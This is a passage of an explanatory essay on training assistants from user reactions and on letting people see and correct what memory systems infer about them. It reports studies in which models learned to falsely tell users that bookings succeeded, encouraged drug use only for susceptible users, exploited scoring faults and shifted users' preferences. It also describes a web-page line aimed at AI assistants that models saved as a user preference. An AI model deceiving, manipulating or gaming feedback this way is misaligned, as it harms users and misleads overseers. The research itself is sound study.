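If an edit stays in the code and the user doesn't complain, the edit may be correct, or it may contain a mistake the user hasn't found yet. Counting silence as approval gives both cases the same score.

Suppose an assistant files receipts and scores 1 for each receipt, or 0 if the user notices a mistake and complains. One filing method leaves out 10% of receipts, and the user always notices, so it averages 0.90. Another puts 20% in plausible but incorrect categories, and the user notices only a quarter of these, so it averages 0.95. Training favours the second method, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

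Training an assistant on people's reactions can reward failure, even when their thanks are sincere. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate judge had accepted. In one experiment, the models dealt with simulated customers who couldn't see the company's database. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. One customer, for example, was delighted because they thought all their flights had been cancelled, but the agent hadn't completed the cancellation.

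After 30 days of this, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%. Training on the true outcomes instead raised it from 28% to 35%, though that model got worse at other tasks. Reading the customers' reactions more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know anything was wrong. This is a particular problem for assistants that work in the background. If an assistant searches a user's email for unpaid invoices and misses some, the user has nothing to react to.

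In another experiment, simulated shoppers did know whether the model had bought the right product, but they were polite. One judge treated messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as success. Three of the five models trained with this judge almost entirely stopped buying anything after learning from one to three such messages on the first night.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the person has given a clear verdict, and ignores silence, vague replies and thanks for the effort. With this judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved by training on true outcomes. Ignoring ambiguous reactions removes most of the false lessons, but it also removes most of the training data. Clear approval was rare, so the four models learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9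 and 22, for unknown reasons.

### Why use isn't the same as benefit

People can also take more of something than they want, even when they know exactly what it is. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather the host moved it out of reach.

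Their model divides a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a considered one. After each item, such as a video, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. If the considered self finds a visit worthwhile overall, the average number of items is:

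1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part is the number of items that benefit the user, and the second is the number the user watches after having had enough. Suppose each beneficial item is worth 2, and every item takes time worth 1. With q at 0.8 and p at 0, the user watches five items, for a net benefit of 5. If the platform makes its videos harder to resist, raising p to 0.8, the user watches nine items, but the net benefit falls to 1. If the platform instead makes them more rewarding, raising q to 8/9 while p stays at 0, the user also watches nine, and the net benefit is 9.

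A developer who sees only that viewing rose from five items to nine can't tell which change happened. If p rises further, to 0.9, a visit has an expected net benefit of −4. A considered self who foresees this won't open the platform, so use rises steadily and then suddenly stops.

The numbers are invented. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, and argue that it can still go wrong by treating what they do as what they want. An assistant that counts every accepted tip as a benefit also treats what users do as what they want.

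The model defines what is good for a person as what their considered self prefers. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it can be wrong, because some people's plans are stricter than is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that impulsive appeal isn't always harmful. If guests eat salad on impulse, for example, a host can safely keep refilling the bowl.

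### Suggestions that create their own evidence

In the crisps example, the guest's wants stay the same throughout the party. An assistant that is present every day may change what a person wants, and then learn from the changed behaviour.

Suppose a pair of smart glasses suggests a coffee at three o'clock every afternoon, and the wearer would otherwise have one on half of all afternoons. On a fifth of afternoons, the wearer follows the suggestion simply because it is there. On the rest, they do what they would have done anyway, so they have coffee on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of afternoons.

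Now suppose that habits gradually follow behaviour. Each week, the share of afternoons on which the wearer would have coffee unprompted moves halfway towards the share on which they actually had it. The unprompted share is 55% after one week and 83% after ten. By then, the wearer has coffee on 86% of afternoons with the suggestion.

Acceptance has risen from 60% to 86%, which in the log looks like the assistant getting better at predicting what this person wants. Training on acceptance would reinforce the suggestion. But by the same calculation, if the glasses had suggested a walk to someone who took one on half of all afternoons, that person would have become equally keen on walking.

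The influence is also hard to detect afterwards. If the developer turned the suggestion off for a day in week ten, coffee drinking would fall only from 86% to 83%. The suggestion would seem to make little difference because the wearer would already have the habit. To see the full effect, the developer would need to compare this wearer with similar people who had never received the suggestion and still had coffee on half of all afternoons. Real habits may form more slowly than this, or not at all, but an acceptance log alone can't show whether one has formed.

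### Models that learned to exploit their users

The glasses in this example change behaviour by accident, but training can also teach a model to manipulate the people who score it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. The conversations were therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and discussions of politics.

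In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy chats, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. If it had treated everyone alike, harmful replies would have lost far more approval from the 98% than they gained from the 2%. Because the model could use users' backgrounds to guess who was susceptible, it could gain the extra approval while losing almost none from the others. The effect persisted even when the backgrounds contained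 no explicit statement that these users were gullible.

The safeguards they tried often failed:

- Mixing in standard safety training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the training data.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.
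- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. With only 2% of users susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to produce harmful behaviour. They also found the same kind of behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

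Later work confirms parts of this. Composer exploited faults in its scoring while serving real customers, though it avoided penalties and didn't manipulate anyone. Kongsilp's models got worse without any strategy, by repeating failures that customers had thanked them for. Neither result shows a commercial assistant singling out vulnerable users, but Williams and colleagues' 2% result suggests that average scores wouldn't reveal it if one did.

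### Whose wants should count

Better measurement wouldn't settle what to do about the afternoon coffee. Suppose having coffee every afternoon is at first worth 4 to the wearer and going without is worth 5, because coffee keeps them awake at night. Ten weeks later, the assistant has changed the reward function it was supposed to serve, so the daily coffee is now worth 8 and going without is worth 3.

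*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) formalizes such cases. Standard models of decision-making have one fixed reward function. The paper's model has a set of possible reward functions, and the AI's actions can affect which one the person has at a given time. The same event can therefore have a different value for the person after their reward function changes.

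An assistant that maximises what the person wants at each moment has a reason to create the coffee habit, because the habit raises the value of their afternoons from 5 to 8. An assistant that goes by the person's original wants avoids this, but it would oppose the coffee even after the person sincerely wanted it, and hold back someone who had come to love running after a reluctant start. An assistant that acts only when the person's earlier and later wants agree can do very little, because useful help often changes what people want.

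Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of alignment and find that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence. Some of the eight definitions may still suit a particular product better than others, but a developer who chooses one is deciding which changes in a person are acceptable, and can't determine that from a log of the person's reactions.

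### Alternatives to scoring reactions

Developers could ask people for a rating later, once the impulse has passed and they have seen the results. This addresses the crisps problem directly. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of extra data can help a platform work out how its content affects people. On a simple task, a few clear judgments can help a lot. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, models learned only from clearly stated approval, given at most seven times in two weeks. Three of the five scored between 54 and 61, though the other two barely improved.

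Later ratings still depend on people answering and being able to check the result. They also don't reveal influence, since the coffee drinker in week ten will honestly say the suggestion was good. Kongsilp suggests also learning from later actions, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. These can expose errors that nobody noticed at the time, and politeness doesn't keep people from returning products, but the evidence arrives late.

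Another option is to withhold help at random and compare what happens with and without it. Cursor's tests compared versions of Composer, which can show which version gets better reactions but not whether programmers are better off with either than with neither. Experiments on social media have gone further and had people stop using it. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, these people didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier, although heavy use would have suggested that they valued it.

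Random withholding needs a measure of benefit other than acceptance, such as how long a repair took or how the person slept. It also has to last long enough, because a one-day gap would miss most of the coffee habit. It isn't acceptable for some kinds of help, such as a warning about hot steam, because people could get burned.

A developer could instead penalise the assistant for changing people. The developer would then have to estimate how the person would have behaved without the assistant, which nobody observes. A simple penalty on change would also discourage teaching, since someone who has learned to descale their coffee machine behaves differently. The developer therefore has to decide which influences are legitimate, the problem Carroll and colleagues describe. Williams and colleagues doubt that any method proposed so far is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

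*AvE* (2020) proposes the last alternative, which is to train assistants to increase people's empowerment without inferring their goals. Empowerment is a person's ability to affect their surroundings through their own actions. One way to measure it is by how much knowing a person's action helps predict what happens next. If a coffee machine has two buttons and a fault makes both produce espresso, knowing which one the person pressed doesn't help predict the drink. After an assistant repairs the fault, the button determines whether the machine makes espresso or cappuccino, so knowing which one was pressed provides one bit of information if both drinks are equally likely. The repair helps the person whichever drink they prefer.

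Myers and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that, over a long enough period, empowerment sets a lower bound on a measure of the person's expected reward. The proof assumes that all reward functions on a certain scale are equally likely, so the bound applies to an average over the many things a person might want and isn't a guarantee for any one person.

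Real people's wants aren't spread evenly like this. An assistant trained only to widen options could work on ones that nobody will use, and its training wouldn't especially favor finishing the task the person cares about today. More options can also be unwelcome. This measure counts moving the bowl of crisps within the guest's reach as help, even if the guest would rather not have it there.

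## Letting people see and correct what was inferred

Assistants that infer what people want will sometimes be wrong, and the person concerned is often best placed to correct them. But that person rarely sees the inference behind a suggestion, and if a wrong inference makes the assistant leave something out, they see no sign of the mistake.

Suppose the cyclist, wearing smart glasses, reads the brake manual and looks back and forth between two passages that seem to contradict each other. The assistant mistakes this for difficulty, as the gaze-aware reading assistant sometimes did, and stores "struggles with technical terms". A month later, the cyclist asks what to top up the brake with, and the assistant answers "brake fluid from a bike shop". To keep things simple, it leaves out that some brakes take mineral oil, others take a fluid called DOT, and the wrong one damages the seals. The cyclist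 has no reason to question the answer, because nothing in it is false.

### Help that never arrives

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured omissions of this kind. Five language models answered 100 everyday questions with different notes about the user in memory. Most of the questions had two or three facts that a person needs to stay safe or choose well.

In one version, the user had remarked in an unrelated chat, for example about organising a garage, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this remark in their own notes on the chat in 78% to 100% of cases. GPT-6 Luna turned it into a general trait, noting that the user "gets anxious easily". Later answers on other topics left out critical facts more often. The share that did so rose from 7% to 14% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 16% to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Across the five models,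 75% to 94% of these omissions came without any sign that something was missing.

Part of the increase came simply from having had an earlier chat. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 percentage points. The evidence of harm is also weak. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of what was in memory. But someone who has never heard of DOT fluid can't fill the gaps in an answer from their own knowledge, as a language model can.

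### Six requirements for a correction

For the cyclist to correct the false inference, six things have to happen:

1. Notice: the cyclist finds out that the assistant has inferred something about them, preferably before it affects an answer.
2. A readable statement: the cyclist can read the inference as a sentence, such as "struggles with technical terms". A General User Model stores its conclusions this way, but other systems may hold them only as numbers inside a neural network.
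3. Evidence: the assistant shows what the sentence rests on, such as five looks back at the same two passages on 3 May. The cyclist can then see that it misunderstood the rereading.
4. A way to change it: the cyclist can delete the sentence, limit it to one subject or replace it with "rereads to compare passages".
5. Spread: the assistant may since have concluded that the cyclist is a beginner and prefers short answers. Anything that depended on the false sentence has to change too.
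6. A check: the cyclist asks about the fluid again, and this time the answer mentions both kinds.

The evidence requirement matters even when the statement is clear, because a false statement may have come from someone other than the user. In another version of Cahyono's test, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the line every time as the user's own preference for very short answers without warnings. After that, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed a critical fact. A user who found this preference in a list would not know where it came from. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the part about warnings, so assistants can avoid this mistake.

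### What ChatGPT saved without being asked

The closest large-scale evidence comes from chat rather than from cameras or body sensors. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained under their legal right of access and then donated. The histories of 65 of these people contained a total of 2,050 memories, short notes that ChatGPT saves for later conversations.

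Only 4% of the memories followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT started the other 96% itself. A search for set phrases misses requests worded differently, but it would have to miss a great many for most memories to have been requested. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, allowed for misspellings and several languages, and still found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. Their data came from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

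Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the memories they studied contained psychological information, mostly about people's wishes and goals. One recorded that the user "did not know what a Gantt chart was" and had learned that it is a project management tool. This may well be accurate, but a later summary could easily turn it into "struggles with technical terms".

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. They checked how much of each memory's wording also appeared in the user's history, which included memories that ChatGPT had already saved. A false memory could therefore make the next one look well grounded. When they compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the figure was 47%.

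They also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups come to about 185 memories, or nearly three for each person who had any, though some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

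These results are fairly good for a chatbot, but they don't carry over to an assistant that watches its user. Dash and colleagues compared memories with text that people had typed. There is no such text to compare with "Struggles with technical terms", because the cyclist never said anything about it.

Zaman and Hoque describe another kind of error, in which a true but temporary fact is stored as permanent. After people asked about a passing symptom, ChatGPT sometimes recorded it as an ongoing condition. Users may not learn of this at the time either, since the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves.

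### What OpenAI lets people change

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. OpenAI announced a new system on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*. OpenAI explained that saved memories became outdated and could contradict each other, such as one about the user training for a marathon and another about their sprained ankle.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new system in which a background process reads many chats and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers. For example, if ChatGPT remembers that a user plans to visit Singapore in July, the process changes this to a past trip once July is over, without the user doing anything. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up.

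According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user can highlight a sentence in the summary and type a correction. Below some answers, a "Sources" panel lists the chats, files or emails that ChatGPT drew on, and the user may be able to mark one as not relevant. These controls at least partly meet several of the requirements and are better than what most people had before.

ChatGPT's controls leave gaps in what users can see and remove. OpenAI states that the summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT may use, and that Sources may not show every factor behind an answer. An inference could therefore affect an answer without appearing in either place. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original source in place. That would do little for the cyclist, since the assistant acted on the false inference without mentioning it, though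 users can also tell ChatGPT not to use the information. To remove something completely, a user has to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps, and the change can take time to reach all of them.

OpenAI tests whether the system carries useful details forward, follows preferences and stays current. The preference test covers instructions similar to corrections, such as not to bring up a certain person, but none of the three tests measures whether a false inference returns after a user corrects it.

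Outsiders may now find this harder to study. According to Zaman and Hoque, individual memories are no longer visible by default and no longer seem to be included in the data users can export. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the older list.

### Models that people can inspect

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before chatbots had memories. Judy Kay of the University of Sydney called a user model "scrutable" if people could examine it. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (2018) gives her definition, under which people can see what the system has concluded about them and, to a degree, how it reached those conclusions. Later researchers added that people should be able to change the model.

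Kay's own software kept each piece of evidence separately and drew a conclusion only when a program needed one. This makes inferences easier to inspect and helps keep mistakes from spreading. If the cyclist deleted the five looks back at the manual, the software would draw its next conclusion without them. In a chatbot that writes summaries of summaries, deleted evidence can still affect later conclusions through the summaries already written.

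Many of the trials took place in education, with tutoring software that shows students its estimate of what they know. Researchers call this an open learner model. *Towards Mining Creative Thinking Patterns from Educational Data* (2022) describes several types. In some, students can see the estimate but change it only by answering more questions. In others, they can edit it directly or negotiate changes with the software. In one type, a student can dispute the estimate, and if the software doesn't accept the challenge, it sets a question on that topic.

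Seeing a system's model of them seems to help students. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) cites a positive effect in an algebra tutor designed to teach self-assessment, and a preliminary study in which people preparing for job interviews improved their skills. But being able to change the model may lower students' trust. Anecdotal evidence suggests that students trusted a tutor more when they couldn't alter its assessment. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) cites an early evaluation in which editable models lowered trust, especially among beginners who doubted their own judgment.

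That makes sense for a tutor, because a student who can type in that they understand fractions gets no independent view of whether they do. But it is weaker evidence against letting people edit an ambient assistant's inferences, many of which are about what the person wants. For example, a test can't show whether the cyclist would like the full explanation.

The interview coach, TARDIS, is closer to an ambient assistant because it assessed people partly by gaze, gestures and voice. It played back recordings of these signals next to its assessments, so learners could see which glance or silence had counted against them. The glasses could do the same with the five looks back at the manual, but this would require storing the recording.

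A more recent trial tested whether people would correct inferences that a chatbot had never written down. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, which reads a language model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class from the model's internal activity. Each estimate appears beside the chat with a confidence percentage. The user can set any of them to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot then answers again.

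Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Some participants hadn't known that the chatbot inferred anything about them. The dashboard showed one man why he had been getting suggestions for dresses.

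Changing an estimate and asking again also showed people help they had been missing. One participant got much shorter answers when they changed the education level or social class. Another got an eight-day trip instead of a ten-day one when he set his class towards "low". Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile.

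Participants liked seeing the estimates (6.1 out of 7) and having the controls (6.0), though five were uncomfortable seeing themselves assessed. Most were students or researchers, and the dashboard was on the screen in front of them. The study therefore shows that people will use such controls when they can't miss them, but not that they would look for a settings page. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argues that people won't make the effort to check a profile unless it is easy and quickly brings visible improvements.

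### Getting a correction to spread

Assistants write new memories partly from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant the code for her front door. That evening it writes the code into a summary of the day, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile. If Alice then deletes her message, the code is still in the summary and the profile. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines correct deletion as removing a message and everything the model derived from it, which current designs don't support.

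Ameur and colleagues planted secrets in long recorded conversations, then had language models write memories from the conversations. When the system deleted a message by destroying only that message's encryption key, someone who later obtained all the stored files and current keys could recover 67 of 71 deleted secrets. The researchers' own method makes each memory's key depend on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it, so destroying one key also makes every later memory that depends on it unreadable. With this method, the same person could recover none of the secrets.

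The drawback is that this also destroys memories that had nothing to do with the secret. If a model saw f messages when it wrote a memory, and the user deletes a random proportion p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about:

(1 − p)^f

With 1% of messages deleted, a memory written from four messages should survive 96% of the time, but one written from 150 only 22%. Measured results were similar, with 3.8% of memories erased when the model worked through four messages at a time and 73% when it summarised whole sessions. If the glasses worked from whole days, one deletion could erase the correct note that the cyclist's brake takes mineral oil. Ameur and colleagues suggest limiting how many messages the model works through at once, or having it rewrite lost memories from the remaining messages.

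Current memory systems mostly fail to forget information when asked. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six of these systems, and a model that kept the whole conversation in view, on 135 requests to forget something. A request counted as successful only if the information was gone, stayed hidden under attempts to extract it, and left unrelated memories intact. No system succeeded on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). Some stored the request like any other message and deleted nothing. Another sometimes deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address.

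Replacing a fact with a new one worked much better. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time, though they often revealed the old value under pressure. So the cyclist may do better to write "rereads to compare passages" than to delete the false sentence. Also, if the deleted sentence was an inference, the assistant can draw the same conclusion again as long as the record of the rereading remains, so it needs a lasting note that the cyclist rejected that conclusion.

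The cyclist might also correct the assistant more generally by saying "going back over a passage doesn't mean I'm stuck". This changes the assistant's behaviour model, so every conclusion that relied on rereading must be rechecked. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with simulated users who had defined "important contacts" by the number of meetings in a certain period and later changed the definition. One memory system never detected the change, and 7.5% of its answers about the affected items were right. Another detected nearly every change and used a language model to recompute the items, but only 6.7% of its answers were right.

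So a model must both notice a change and work out the new answer. The four smaller models that Xu and colleagues tested got at most a quarter of these items right, while an exact calculation got at least 91%. Most of this gap closed when the models wrote small programs to do the counting, and a stronger model that could see all the records came close to the exact calculation. However, "important contacts" are easy to count, while no program can calculate exactly whether someone finds a term difficult.

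Recalculating also requires the original evidence. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) reports that a correction pointing to a specific mistake often worked while the whole conversation was still available. Even these corrections failed once a compressed memory held the wrong answer without its source. ChatGPT's Computer History could create the same problem for its users, because it deletes raw events after 48 hours but can keep the written summary.

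Even a successful correction may not last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrongly recorded its location as the bathroom. The agent corrected this to the kitchen but later got its location wrong again, although it hadn't moved. The check that the assistant's behaviour has changed therefore needs repeating later.

### When a correction is only more evidence

An assistant can treat a correction as one more clue to what the person wants, or as an instruction that it has to follow. Robotics research provides a good example of the first approach. Robots traditionally gave way when someone pushed them, then returned to their planned path. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot arm learn from the push instead. It compared the path it had planned with the one the push suggested, and updated its reward function:

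new weights = old weights + α × (features of the suggested path − features of the planned path)

The features describe the path, for example how close a cup stays to the table, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If someone pushes the arm down, the robot gives more weight to staying close to the table and keeps the cup low for the rest of the task. In a user study, this robot did its tasks better and required less effort from people than one that gave way to pushes without learning from them.

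A push can change more than the person intended. Pushing the arm down may also tilt the cup, and the robot would then infer from the formula that the person likes the cup tilted. In later work, the same group had the robot learn about only one feature from each push. Spoken corrections have the same problem. If the cyclist interrupts with "just tell me which fluid", the assistant may learn that they dislike explanations, when they only wanted a short answer because they had oil on their hands.

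If the assistant treats a correction as evidence, other evidence can also outweigh it. Suppose the assistant puts the probability that the cyclist struggles with technical terms at 0.9, and the cyclist says that they don't. The assistant assumes that people who struggle would say this 30% of the time, out of pride, and that others would say it 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability only to 0.75. If people who struggle are twice as likely to reread something, the probability rises to 0.86 the next time the cyclist rereads and to 0.92 the time after that, which is higher than before the correction.

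A binding correction avoids this, but people can be wrong about themselves. A beginner may wrongly insist that they know which fluid to use. People may also mean a correction to apply less widely than the assistant takes it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports an interview with a user whose AI companion interrupted a life-or-death role-play scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. The memory may have been true, so the companion needed a rule about when to use it rather than to have it deleted.

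One solution is for the assistant to act on the correction even if its own estimate doesn't change. If the cyclist asks for full explanations, the assistant gives them, even if it estimates a 0.9 probability that the cyclist will find some of the words hard. It can still briefly explain "DOT" and warn that the wrong fluid damages the seals. If it later has strong evidence that the cyclist has changed their mind, it can ask, but it shouldn't go back to short answers on its own. This works for preferences about help, but less well for facts such as whether the water tank is full. If the assistant has just seen the tank, it should say what it saw.

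### Designs for sensor data

Sensor data makes correction harder because there is far more of it and it includes other people. Developers can let people see inferences from it in several ways, which differ in how much attention they require, how sensitive a record they leave and what they do for bystanders.

A notice at the moment of use would tell the cyclist that the assistant had shortened its answer because they might find technical terms hard. This reveals the inference when it matters, and can also show that the assistant withheld help. Cahyono tested a simple version by instructing models to keep essential information and to say when they had left details out. In the hardest condition, where the user also asked for simple answers, the share of Gemini's answers with unannounced gaps fell from 54% to 5%. But 58% of its answers still missed a critical fact, compared with 68% before.

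Another method recovered more of the facts. The model first listed what the user needed to know, without seeing its notes about the user, and then wrote the simplified answer around that list. This lowered the share of answers with a gap to 44% for Gemini, and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. The method protects people who never correct anything and needs only one extra model call.

Notices need no additional record, but each one takes some of the wearer's attention. On glasses they would have to be brief and preferably silent, since hearing "you seem to struggle with technical terms" in a bike shop would be worse than getting the short answer. A notice to the wearer also doesn't help a bystander the assistant has inferred something about.

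Periodic reviews let people choose a convenient time, but may give them too much to read. If every ten-minute Computer History entry were as long as the one MacStories published, an eight-hour day would produce about 33,000 words, which would take more than two hours to read. A weekly page with only the new conclusions would be manageable, although the assistant would have to keep the evidence behind each conclusion for at least a week. That evidence may include information about other people. The MacStories entry named a colleague, who had no page to review. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that such controls leave users to notice what the system shouldn't have kept and to fix it one memory at a time. It therefore asks what assistants should exclude from memory by default. Such exclusions would also protect people who never open the page.

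Asking for confirmation before storing an inference prevents errors from spreading, because the assistant can't build on an inference the user has rejected. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends letting users review what a system will store, and separating what they said from what the system inferred. The record stays small if the assistant discards whatever the user doesn't confirm. However, this design demands the most attention of all these designs. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved a memory about once every 11 messages, and few people would answer confirmation requests carefully that often.

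People also differ in what they want to manage. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews with disabled people about options such as choosing for each message whether the assistant should remember it. One participant, who learned only during the interview that assistants remember anything, thought such options would be helpful. Another thought the assistant might simply need better training. Confirmation seems best for the few inferences that are both lasting and sensitive, such as those about health or ability. Even then, the wearer can't consent for a friend whose voice the microphone picked up.

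Expiry requires no attention and makes the record smaller. It is also the only one of these designs that helps bystanders who don't know that a recording exists. To work, it has to delete the data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running assistants, warns that many systems only give old memories less weight, so the right question can still retrieve them. If the evidence expires before the conclusion, the cyclist can no longer show that the conclusion is wrong, so the conclusion should expire first or at the same time. The cyclist's corrections should outlast both, or the assistant will restore the false conclusion the next time it rereads the record. Expiry also can't remove an error that the assistant makes again every week.

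Outside audits can find inferences that no user has noticed. An auditor could have two actors wear identical glasses and do the same repair, with one told to keep rereading the manual. Both would later ask the same questions about brakes. If the actor who reread consistently got answers that were shorter or left out warnings, the assistant would have inferred something from the rereading, whether or not the inference appeared on any page. Cahyono's test works this way with text, changing only one thing in memory between versions.

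Such an audit doesn't require users' attention, and recordings made in a studio show only people who agreed to take part. But an auditor needs about 300 answers from each pair of glasses to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missing facts from 7% to 14%, so a cyclist couldn't spot that difference from their own conversations. Actors may also reread less naturally than real readers do, so the auditor should check that the effect appears with recordings of people who were actually comparing passages.

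An auditor with access to the model's internals could also use a method like TalkTuner's to look for the estimate inside the network. That could show what the assistant had inferred, not only that its answers had changed. But it works only for traits the auditor thought to look for, so the auditor would have to check specifically for "struggles with technical terms".

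## Legal rights to challenge an inference

A legal right to challenge an inference is harder to take away than a memory page or a correction box, which developers can withdraw whenever they like. However, the right may cover less than the person needs.

Suppose a new parent uses an ambient assistant on a phone and a watch. For three weeks, the watch has recorded about five hours of sleep a night, and the phone's microphone has picked up a flatter voice than before. The assistant concludes that the parent is "probably depressed", stops mentioning evening invitations and starts suggesting easier tasks. The parent is exhausted but not depressed. They want to see the assistant's conclusion, have it corrected and prevent the same mistake from happening again.

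### Whether a conclusion is personal data

In the European Union, the parent would start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The sleep times and voice recordings clearly qualify. A company's conclusions from them are a harder case, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) hasn't always treated conclusions as personal data.

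In *YS and Others* (2014), three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal documents analysing their cases. Two of them had received permits but no reasons, according to the European Database of Asylum Law. The CJEU held that facts about the applicants, such as their nationality and religion, were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. The analysis described how the authority had applied the law, and an applicant couldn't check it for accuracy as they could a date of birth. The authority could also provide a full and intelligible summary of the personal data instead of the documents themselves. If judges saw the assistant's inference as this kind of analysis, the parent could obtain the sleep times but not the conclusion.

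The CJEU took a broader view of personal data in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, had failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The accountants' institute refused because it said the script wasn't personal data, and Ireland's data protection commissioner agreed. The court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect, so both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments counted.

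The inference "probably depressed" relates to the parent in all of these ways. It describes their state of mind, the assistant uses it to adjust its help, and they have already missed out on some invitations because of it. It is also closer to an examiner's comment than to a legal analysis, because it assesses a person. The parent therefore has a strong claim to see the conclusion under the GDPR's right of access, and the company must normally reply within a month. The company might still rely on *YS* to withhold the reasoning behind the conclusion.

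### Correcting an opinion

The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data corrected, but Nowak couldn't use this right to correct his wrong answers after the exam. The CJEU said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and the purpose of an exam script is to show what the candidate knew that day, mistakes included. The record would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost part of one, or failed to record the examiner's evaluation correctly.

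The parent could look for similar faults. The microphone may have recorded their partner's voice, the watch may have been on its charger for half the night, or the app may have stored "depressed" when the model's output was "tired". But if the sensors worked and the system did reach this conclusion, the company could argue that the record is accurate because it correctly states the system's assessment. The parent could reply that the record is meant to help the assistant respond to their actual state, and that a wrong description is inaccurate for this purpose. The parent's argument seems better, since people don't use an assistant to find out how it assesses them, but *Nowak* doesn't settle the question.

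Some smaller remedies avoid this argument. The parent can ask the company to complete the record with a statement that there is a newborn in the house. They can also require it to restrict its use of the disputed conclusion while it checks whether that conclusion is accurate.

### Health data and consent

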